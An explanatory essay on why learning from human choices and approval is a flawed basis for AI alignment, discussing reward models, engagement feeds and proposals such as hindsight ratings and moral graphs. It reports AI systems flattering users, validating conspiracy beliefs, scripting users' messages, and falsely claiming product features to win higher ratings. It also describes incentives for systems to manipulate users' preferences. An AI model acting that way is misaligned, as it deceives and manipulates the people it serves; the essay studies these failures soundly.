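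Systems that use rubrics can still depend on comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting which of two answers people preferred.

A rubric gives reasons for a score, which were missing from the rankings of Ruth and Colin, the two car sellers. But people may understand those reasons differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%, but some people meant that the system should cite its sources, some that it should follow experts, and some that it should be willing to give unpopular views.

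### The same behaviour, the opposite goal

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a system could discover this for itself. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Suppose a man always takes tea when he could have coffee. Several combinations fit:

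| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Watching him for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the system knows what he would do in every situation, and the combinations still fit equally well. A system that adopted the second combination would try to give him as little of what he wants as possible.

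When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. Turning the first row into the second takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two programs have nearly the same length. The third row needs only a description of his behaviour, so it is about as simple as any combination can be. It is a plausible conjecture that a realistic account of a person is longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes what he will pay for chocolate, and why it affects him less when he buys wine.

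The noisy-choice model avoids the problem only because researchers assume that β is positive, since reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every probability the same. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because a system has to assume that they are trying to answer correctly.

We work out what other people want every day, and nobody seriously believes that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must already share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong, and that designers have to build such assumptions in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A choice made after long thought would then count for more than a hasty one. This assumption is sensible, and it would rule out the man who wants as little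 as possible of what he likes. But it is a judgement about which choices deserve trust, so we can't get it from observation alone.

### Why a sum of rewards can't keep a promise

Many systems that learn from behaviour also assume that the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the rewards at each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …

where *s* is the state of the world at that step and *a* is the action. Suppose a man may or may not promise on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday. If he promised, helping is better than staying at home. If he didn't, he would rather stay at home. By Saturday, his situation looks the same either way, because the description of the state covers only where he is and what he could do that day.

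If he promised, Monday's reward is the same whether he goes or stays, so the sum favours going only if

R(help) > R(stay)

If he made no promise, Monday's reward again makes no difference, and the sum favours staying only if

R(stay) > R(help)

No pair of numbers satisfies both. The designers can solve this by including "has promised to help" in the description of Saturday's state, but they must then know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

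Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that the difficulty is general. Whether we define a task as a set of acceptable ways to behave, a ranking of ways to behave or a ranking of courses of events, there are some tasks that no step-by-step reward can express. They also found that such rewards can express many tasks, and gave efficient methods for checking whether a given task is one of them.

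This limitation matters less for a chatbot than for a household robot. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model scored each complete answer together with its prompt, so the score could depend on anything in the text, including a promise. But if an assistant works for someone over several months, a promise from March may no longer be in the text that the reward model scores in June.

### The preferentist approach

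*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the word "preferentist" for research that relies on some or all of four theses:

- **Behaviour.** People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- **Rationality.** To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
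- **Serving one person.** A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- **Serving many people.** A system aligned with several people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

A developer who fits a reward model to comparisons relies on the first thesis. Training a chatbot to maximise the resulting score puts the third or fourth into practice, even if the developer has never considered either. The assumptions behind the equations face these objections:

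| Modelling assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Errors are random | Habits, cravings and the wording of a question push people the same way each time |
| Every pair of options has a ranking | Some people are torn between careers even after a small improvement to one |
| One set of scores fits all raters | Raters often disagree because their tastes differ |
| The share of votes shows the strength of a preference | People agree about spelling mistakes as much as about dangerous advice |
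| Rewards add up step by step | The value of an act can depend on an earlier promise |
| Preferences stay the same | People change, sometimes because of the system itself |
| A score is enough without reasons | Two people can rank the same options alike for different reasons and disagree about a new one |

On the sixth assumption, *Constructive Alignment* adds that a system aligned with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

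*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. About 53% treated values as static, and 91% didn't specify which group's values they meant.

The reviewers found these papers by starting from four influential ones, including those by Christiano and Ouyang and their colleagues, and looking at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. The starting papers were mostly about learning from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most of the others used preferences and maximised something. The sample also leaves out the recent work on rubrics. The reviewers agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximisation, but only 51% of the time about whether it treated values as static, so we can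 learn little from the 53% figure. The most striking result is that so few papers on human values defined values, although leaving them undefined doesn't commit an engineer to the view that they are preferences.

### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell has made the most developed case for building AI around preferences. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that it should treat human behaviour as evidence about them. He was mainly worried about machines that pursue a fixed goal that their designers got slightly wrong.

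Suppose a system could book a trip for a user. It thinks there is a 70% chance that he would value the trip at +10 and a 30% chance that he would value it at −20. Booking it without asking has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1

If it asks first, and he accepts the trip only if he wants it, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7

So the system should ask him whether he wants the trip. Asking would gain nothing if it were already certain that he did, so uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people correct it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is.

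The proposal doesn't require people to be perfectly rational. If the user gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking is still worth 5.25 − 1.5 = 3.75. But the system has to assume that his answers are more often right than wrong, so it still needs the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It also has to allow that he may have no settled preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that the game needs a separate payoff for each of a person's competing values and must allow some options to go unranked. Russell's main idea could still work with that change, since a system that isn't sure whether someone has a preference also has a reason to ask.

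### Does a useful approximation need a theory of wellbeing?

A simpler defence is that these models are tools for prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the Bradley–Terry model is a local approximation and doesn't imply that human values are a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts much of this. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent that well enough. Raters also normally say which answer follows the instructions better, not what would make their lives go better, and they can judge that while holding any theory of wellbeing or none.

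The assumptions a developer must make when using ratings depend on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to more cases, provide evidence about some independent fact, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. If 25 out of 100 raters choose B, they have misapplied the guidelines on the first view, provided some evidence for B on the second, and cast a minority vote on the third. Coyne recommends deciding separately for each aspect of an answer what the ratings are for. For example, raters might provide evidence about an answer's accuracy but have authority over how polite it should be. None of the three roles requires the developer to believe that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences.

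Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, makes a more ambitious defence of learning from comparisons. Political philosophers disagree about whether we need a picture of a perfectly just society before we can make an actual one less unjust. Pattison thinks we don't, and that learning from comparisons likewise improves AI systems by reducing obvious harms and revising the results. This is persuasive for harms that everyone can recognise, such as instructions for making a bomb, but less so if the only test of improvement is whether raters prefer the new version, because any mistake they consistently make will then count as progress.

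The defence also requires developers to use the score only for the kind of decision it was learned from. A travel site can learn from a woman's bookings that she will pay $40 to avoid changing trains, and rank her search results accordingly. Those bookings give it no information about whether she should take a job abroad, far from her parents. If a general assistant advises her about the job, its developers can no longer say that they are only predicting her choice of train.

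## What happens when systems optimise for what people choose or approve?

A travel site that misjudges how much a woman will pay to avoid changing trains does her little harm. Social media feeds and chatbots rely on similar evidence but affect much more of people's lives. Most feeds rank posts by how likely people are to click, reply or linger, and developers train chatbots partly on which answers people approve of. If choice and approval are sometimes poor evidence of what is good for people, these systems should go wrong in predictable ways. Researchers have begun to check whether they do, but their studies measure different outcomes. A system can make people's beliefs less accurate, or their decisions less their own, without making them worse off overall.

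### More scrolling, less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. But the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

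- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time a post takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which the model calls its moreishness.

On average, a visit then has these results:

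posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the reflective self is interested. The second part covers the time after that, when the user would rather leave but keeps getting hooked. Suppose that *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so that the reflective self stays interested for ten posts on average. If the platform makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else, this happens:

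| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts seen per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform would record longer and longer visits until the user abruptly quit, and the visits would be longest when the user was getting nothing out of them.

But visits of 14 posts could also be a good sign. If the posts had no moreishness and were interesting enough to hold the reflective self for 14 posts, the visit would be worth 7. The platform can't tell from the length of a visit whether it is worth 7 or 1.

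Moreish posts can also be better posts. Suppose that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. Raising *p* from 0 to about 0.68 then lengthens the average visit from 10 posts to about 12 and nearly doubles its value, from 5 to 9.7. If the platform keeps raising *p* until visits reach their maximum of about 24 posts, the value falls to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to value only over the first part of this range.

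The platform in this model aims only to benefit its users, but it fails because it infers what they want from what they do. A preference satisfaction theorist can accept this objection to revealed preference, because the users' reflective preferences go unsatisfied. The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user, though people's plans for themselves can be too strict. A model can also show only that engagement and value might diverge. Evidence that they do has to come from asking people about what they see, and from the experiments in which people left social media or limited their use of it.

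### What users say about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

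Overall, people said they wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted the political tweets that the ranking selected less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement. The extra time therefore comes with a very small gain in how much people say they want the tweets they see, and with a loss for political tweets.

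The ranking also changed the tone of what people saw. These figures compare the engagement-ranked tweets with the recent ones:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

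Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers felt more of all four emotions. The audit therefore doesn't show that the ranking simply made people miserable. It measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents. The audit's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but it doesn't show that either feed leaves people better off, partly because someone may reasonably want to read about an injustice that makes them angry.

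One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by choosing each person's ten favourites from the twenty or so tweets. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards the other. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility avoided most of this problem, but it required a judgement about which tweets were better as well as the users' preferences. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and a platform with millions might find civil posts from opponents that people would be glad to read.

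### The flattering update

Chatbot developers can ask people directly whether an answer was good. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the model did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI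 had no test for flattery then, and it trusted the users' ratings over the testers' doubts.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI made so many changes at once that we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. It also didn't measure how the update affected anyone's wellbeing. But the episode shows that users can approve of a version in a trial even though its developers later think people shouldn't have it.

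OpenAI also gives some evidence in favour of approval. It says the thumbs-down signal is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped convince the company, within two days of the release, that it had made a mistake. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later find out that an answer was bad, but not if the answers have changed what satisfies them.

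### Advice that takes your side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery in experiments, first checking how common it was. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

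They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. For some, the researchers had made the chatbot flattering, and for others they had not. In the other two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The table shows how the flattering version changed people's answers compared with the other version:

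| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral replies | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as AI or human | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Neither a warm tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. People who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more, which is worrying because many people turn to a chatbot for an outside opinion.

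In both experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments are strong evidence about accuracy. Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so the two groups in the live chat should have been equally in the right on average. They reached different conclusions, so at least one group was mistaken about its conflicts. The experiments are weaker evidence about wellbeing. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do straight after the conversation, and didn't follow up on whether anyone lost a friend. They also compared a flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, not with getting no advice. Some people apologise too readily, and a little encouragement might be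 good for them.

People can give high ratings to answers that don't satisfy their preferences, so approval can't be equated with preference satisfaction. Suppose a man wants to know the truth about whether he treated his sister badly, and he asks a chatbot. If it falsely tells him that he did nothing wrong, he may be delighted and rate it highly, but he hasn't got what he wanted. The preference satisfaction theory implies that the honest answer would have been better for him in this respect. A system trained on his rating learns to make people feel satisfied instead of satisfying their preferences.

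### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, using software that kept the conversations private. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less in keeping with their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered just because they can no longer steer by the stars.

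Usually they could tell only that a conversation had the potential to do this. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. In some of these, Claude told users they were right about elaborate conspiracies against them. In other conversations, it wrote a user's romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges, with instructions on when to send them. The rate of moderate or severe potential was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% in those about software development.

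The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that seemed not to fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most people who regret a message probably don't go back to tell the chatbot, so the true figures may be higher.

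In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored more disempowering answers above less disempowering ones. They suggest that short-term preferences may be a poor basis for training, but they allow that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, in which case the conversations might be giving them what they want.

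Anthropic's announcement of the study reported, however, that the share of positive ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts and regretted it. Approval therefore did reflect something that mattered to people once they had seen the results. The exception was that users who had acted on false beliefs kept giving high ratings. We should expect this, because someone who has embraced a conspiracy theory doesn't see it as a mistake.

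A language model classified the conversations, and over 95% of its verdicts were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a verdict of "moderate" counts as close even if the human said "mild", and the exact percentages are less certain than they look. The study also defined what it measured in terms of accuracy and autonomy, and didn't measure whether anyone's life went worse. A shy man might marry the woman he sent scripted messages to and be very happy. Someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself would still say he lost something, but a hedonist would disagree.

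### Companions that people want

Trials of companion-like chatbots come closer to measuring wellbeing. In 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues reported randomised trials with about 3,500 people. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and measured liking and wanting separately, as neuroscientists had done with rats. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. Signs of wanting persisted, but a month of regular use did not clearly improve people's psychological and social health.

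A developer who tested these versions by how much people liked them, or how attached they became, would choose a moderately relationship-seeking one. The trials suggest that this version would not measurably benefit users, but they don't show that it would harm them. A preference satisfaction theorist would not see the lack of a health benefit as an objection if people valued the company for its own sake. But if people mainly felt a pull to return, without finding the conversations attractive, the chatbot would do little for their wellbeing under a theory that counts only genuine attraction.

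### When a system changes its own judge

A person who becomes attached to a chatbot may judge it differently from the person who first tried it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* sets out the general problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores everything a system does. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. Its total score is still a sum of rewards for each state *s* and action *a*, but each reward now depends on θ:

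U = R_θ(s₁, a₁) + R_θ(s₂, a₂) + …

To calculate this, designers have to decide which θ to use at each step.

Suppose an app plans a man's evenings. Option one offers things he already enjoys and doesn't change his preferences. An evening of it scores 6. Option two scores only 2 by the preferences he starts with, but after three evenings it changes them, and by his new preferences it scores 10. The verdict depends on whose preferences we use and on how long the plan lasts:

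| Preferences used | Four evenings of option one | Four evenings of option two | Ten evenings of option one | Ten evenings of option two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those he starts with | 24 | 8 | 60 | 20 |
| Those he has on each evening | 24 | 16 | 60 | 76 |
| Those he ends with | 24 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Option one is always better by his initial preferences, and option two is always better by his final ones. If we score each evening by the preferences he has that evening, option one wins over four evenings (24 to 16) and option two wins over ten (76 to 60), because the longer plan gives the app time to make up for the three bad evenings it took to change him. These totals assume that a 6 from his old self and a 10 from his new self are on the same scale, which is as doubtful as it was for the skydiver's past and present selves.

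The scores don't show whether option two is good for him. The app has manipulated him if option two consists of conspiracy videos, but it has taught him well if option two consists of Italian lessons, which he hated until he could follow a conversation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that the influence in its own examples can also seem desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. As with the four women in the village, what we think of the change depends on how it came about and what it was for, which the scores don't record.

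Existing methods roughly correspond to rows of the table. Learning someone's preferences once and then pursuing them for months resembles the first row. A feed trained to maximise clicks over a long period resembles the second, because users click according to what they want at the time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the third, which rewards the system for winning the rater over by any means, including flattery.

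Optimising for people's initial preferences can trap them, though it may seem the safest choice because the system gains nothing by making people easier to please. If a man in therapy starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them. Such a system can also push people into lives they hate. The paper borrows Parfit's youthful ambition to be a poet and imagines an assistant that keeps its user writing poems long after he has come to dislike it, because he originally wanted to.

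Making the system plan only a short way ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It removes the incentive for influence that takes a long time to produce results, such as the change in the man's evenings. But it encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but eventually makes users trust the site less. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds faults in all of them. The most cautious allows a system to act only if the results are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose that an evening without the app scores 3 by both the man's old and new preferences. The rule excludes option two because it scores only 2 by his old preferences. If option one would score below 3 by his new preferences, the rule excludes that too, and the app can't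 act. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of how to do it.

The argument shows what incentives a system has. It does not show how far deployed systems have changed anyone's preferences, or that induced preferences count for less. The summative theory would favour the longer plan with option two if the man's new attraction to it is genuine, even though he may have a complaint about how he acquired that attraction.

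### Which influence is acceptable?

*Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper from January 2026, builds on this framework. It starts from the claim that systems can't avoid influencing preferences, so designers should decide which influence to permit. The system should try to improve people's wellbeing, which the paper takes to include both satisfied preferences and objective parts of a good life, within five constraints:

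- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** At the end of the period, people should not look back and wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence.** Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The factual beliefs behind their preferences should not become less accurate.
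- **Empowerment.** The less certain the system is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

Unlike the scores, the requirement about factual beliefs rules out the conspiracy videos and permits the Italian lessons. It would also count against a chatbot that confirms a user's delusions, however highly the user rates it. But it doesn't apply to influence that involves no factual error, so an app that gradually made a man care about nothing except a harmless game could satisfy it.

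Requiring reflective endorsement wouldn't necessarily stop that app, because the man might end up glad that it had changed him. The limit on influence might, but only if someone can say how he would have developed without the app. For a tutoring system, the paper suggests comparing the student with one who had a human tutor. It doesn't specify how large the limits should be or how to measure preferences that nobody can observe directly, and it tests none of this on real users. It calls the constraints "meta-preferences", but acknowledges that they reflect normative choices. Designers who adopt them are relying on a view about which changes are good for people, and they can't derive that view from the preferences themselves.

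People could also choose how a system influences them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that someone else imposes. If a woman authorised an assistant to help her live up to her own longer-term aims, its influence would be much less objectionable than a feed's.

People consent at a particular time, though, and can later withdraw their consent. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she withdraws that consent, telling it to forget her earlier request and order her a burger. Obeying her would defeat the purpose of the earlier request, but refusing would overrule an adult's choice about what to eat. The assistant could have asked her at the start how to tell a real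 change of mind from a craving, but she might change her mind about that too.

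## What could systems model or serve instead?

Alice's assistant needs a better model of what she wants than her latest request provides, and it needs guidance on how to use that model. A proposal can improve a system's model of people without making the system any better for them, just as a good poker player can understand what her opponents want and use that knowledge to win their money.

### Judging advice after the results are in

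Raters usually judge a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot can then earn a higher rating just by making them more hopeful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating later, when people can see what happened. The rating then reflects the utility of what followed rather than the utility people expected from what they believed when the conversation ended.

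Waiting for real consequences is slow and could hurt people, so the researchers have a language model simulate what a person does next and how it turns out. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it is based on the facts about the options, not on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses, using 10,000 comparisons for each. In the shopping version, a customer needs a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. A purchase scores −1 if the product lacks the feature. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 television would have done scores 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0. When the chatbot learned from immediate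 ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their purchases got worse. It also learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it.

A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings during training, but the researchers then tried two shopping chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
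| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that later ratings catch exaggeration that immediate ratings miss. However, the researchers gave each participant a requirement, so everyone knew what they wanted, and people learned the result within minutes. Hindsight is less useful when people misremember an experience, as did the students who chose to repeat the longer trial in cold water. It also fails when the advice has changed the person, as with the Claude users who acted on false beliefs but still gave high ratings.

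### Leaving hard choices open

A single score for each option forces a ranking on the woman torn between law and music. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends several representations that don't. One gives each option a vector, which is a list of separate scores for each thing she cares about. This works much like Aumann's use of several utility functions. Another gives each option a range of utilities.

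Ranges can fail in a surprisingly simple case. Suppose she prefers either career with an extra $1,000 to the same career without it, and has no other preferences among the four options. Suppose also that the system ranks one option above another only if its whole range is higher. The range for law with $1,000 must then start above the end of the range for law. It must also start no higher than the end of the range for music, or she would prefer it to music. But the range for music ends below the start of the range for music with $1,000, which by the same reasoning starts no higher than the end of the range for law. So the range for law with $1,000 would have to start both above and below the same point, which is impossible. Two scores for each option solve the problem:

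| | If security matters more | If music matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Law with $1,000 | 11 | 7 |
| Law | 10 | 6 |
| Music with $1,000 | 9 | 10 |
| Music | 8 | 9 |

When neither of two options ranks above the other, the system can leave the decision to the user. But if it scores options on too many separate values and ranks one above another only when it wins on all of them, it will do this nearly every time. Suppose two options score independently and at random on each value. One of them will win on every value half the time if there are two values, but only once in 512 comparisons if there are ten. A useful assistant therefore needs some way to weigh values against each other.

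*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests that an AI system's own preferences should leave some options unranked against each other. Suppose an assistant can earn a reward of 10 for a shopping list and only 4 for a difficult tax return. If it tries to maximize its total reward, it has an incentive to talk its user into asking for shopping lists. It would have no such incentive if it ranked the ways of doing each task but never ranked one task against the other. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to build this into systems on a large scale.

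### Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide

To capture how people weigh their values, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes modeling a decision in three steps. First, a person evaluates the options by each of their values separately. Next, they commensurate the results, which means weighing them against each other as far as they can. Finally, they decide using the resulting ranking, which may have gaps.

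The paper's example of a hard choice is whether to stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose a woman facing this choice could move to either of two such countries, and evaluates her options like this:

| Option | Political freedom (out of 10) | Material security (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Move to the richer country | 1 | 8 |
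| Move to the poorer country | 1 | 6 |

Suppose she thinks freedom should get between 30% and 60% of the weight, but can't be more precise. At 30%, moving to the richer country scores 5.9 and staying scores 4.1. At 60%, moving scores 3.8 and staying scores 6.2. So she can't rank these two options, though she ranks the richer country above the poorer one at any weight. She can rule out the poorer country, and she might stay for now because she can still move later. A model with a fixed weight of 45% would recommend staying, by 5.15 to 4.85, without showing that she was torn.

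Now suppose her daughter needs expensive medical treatment, and she decides that freedom should get at most 20% of the weight. Moving to the richer country is then the better choice at every weight she would accept. The three-step model can predict this change because it records what she cares about and how her circumstances affect the weighing. A ranking of the original options could not predict it, for the same reason that Ruth's and Colin's rankings didn't predict what they would do when a lie was safe.

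However, more parts mean more ways to explain the same behaviour. She might stay because she loves freedom, has little fear of poverty or thinks poorly of the other countries. The paper suggests using language models to fill in what words like "free" and "helpful" mean, since these models have learned from a great deal of human writing. It presents the three steps as a description of how people decide, but offers no experiment to test them.

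### Thick models and the moral graph

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences mix people's values with impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction. Instructions in plain text have a different weakness, which is that they can be read in several ways. If a developer tells a system to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the system might provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold. They compare these models to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say with them. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical.

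The most developed example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The paper defines a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where the person considers attending to them part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second check reflects a value. This definition is more precise than a word like "honesty", because one honest person may attend to the limits of the evidence and another to how a listener could misunderstand.

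The method, called moral graph elicitation, has three main steps:

1. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult message. It asks what they would pay attention to, and summarises the answer on a "values card" that they can edit.
2. People read short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and say whether that person became wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given context if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the old one, because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it with something else.
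3. The researchers draw an arrow from one value to another when most people agree that the second is wiser. They then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed for web pages. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the support for A also counts in favour of D.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics. Participants chose one of three messages, including one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process took each participant about 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and as many thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

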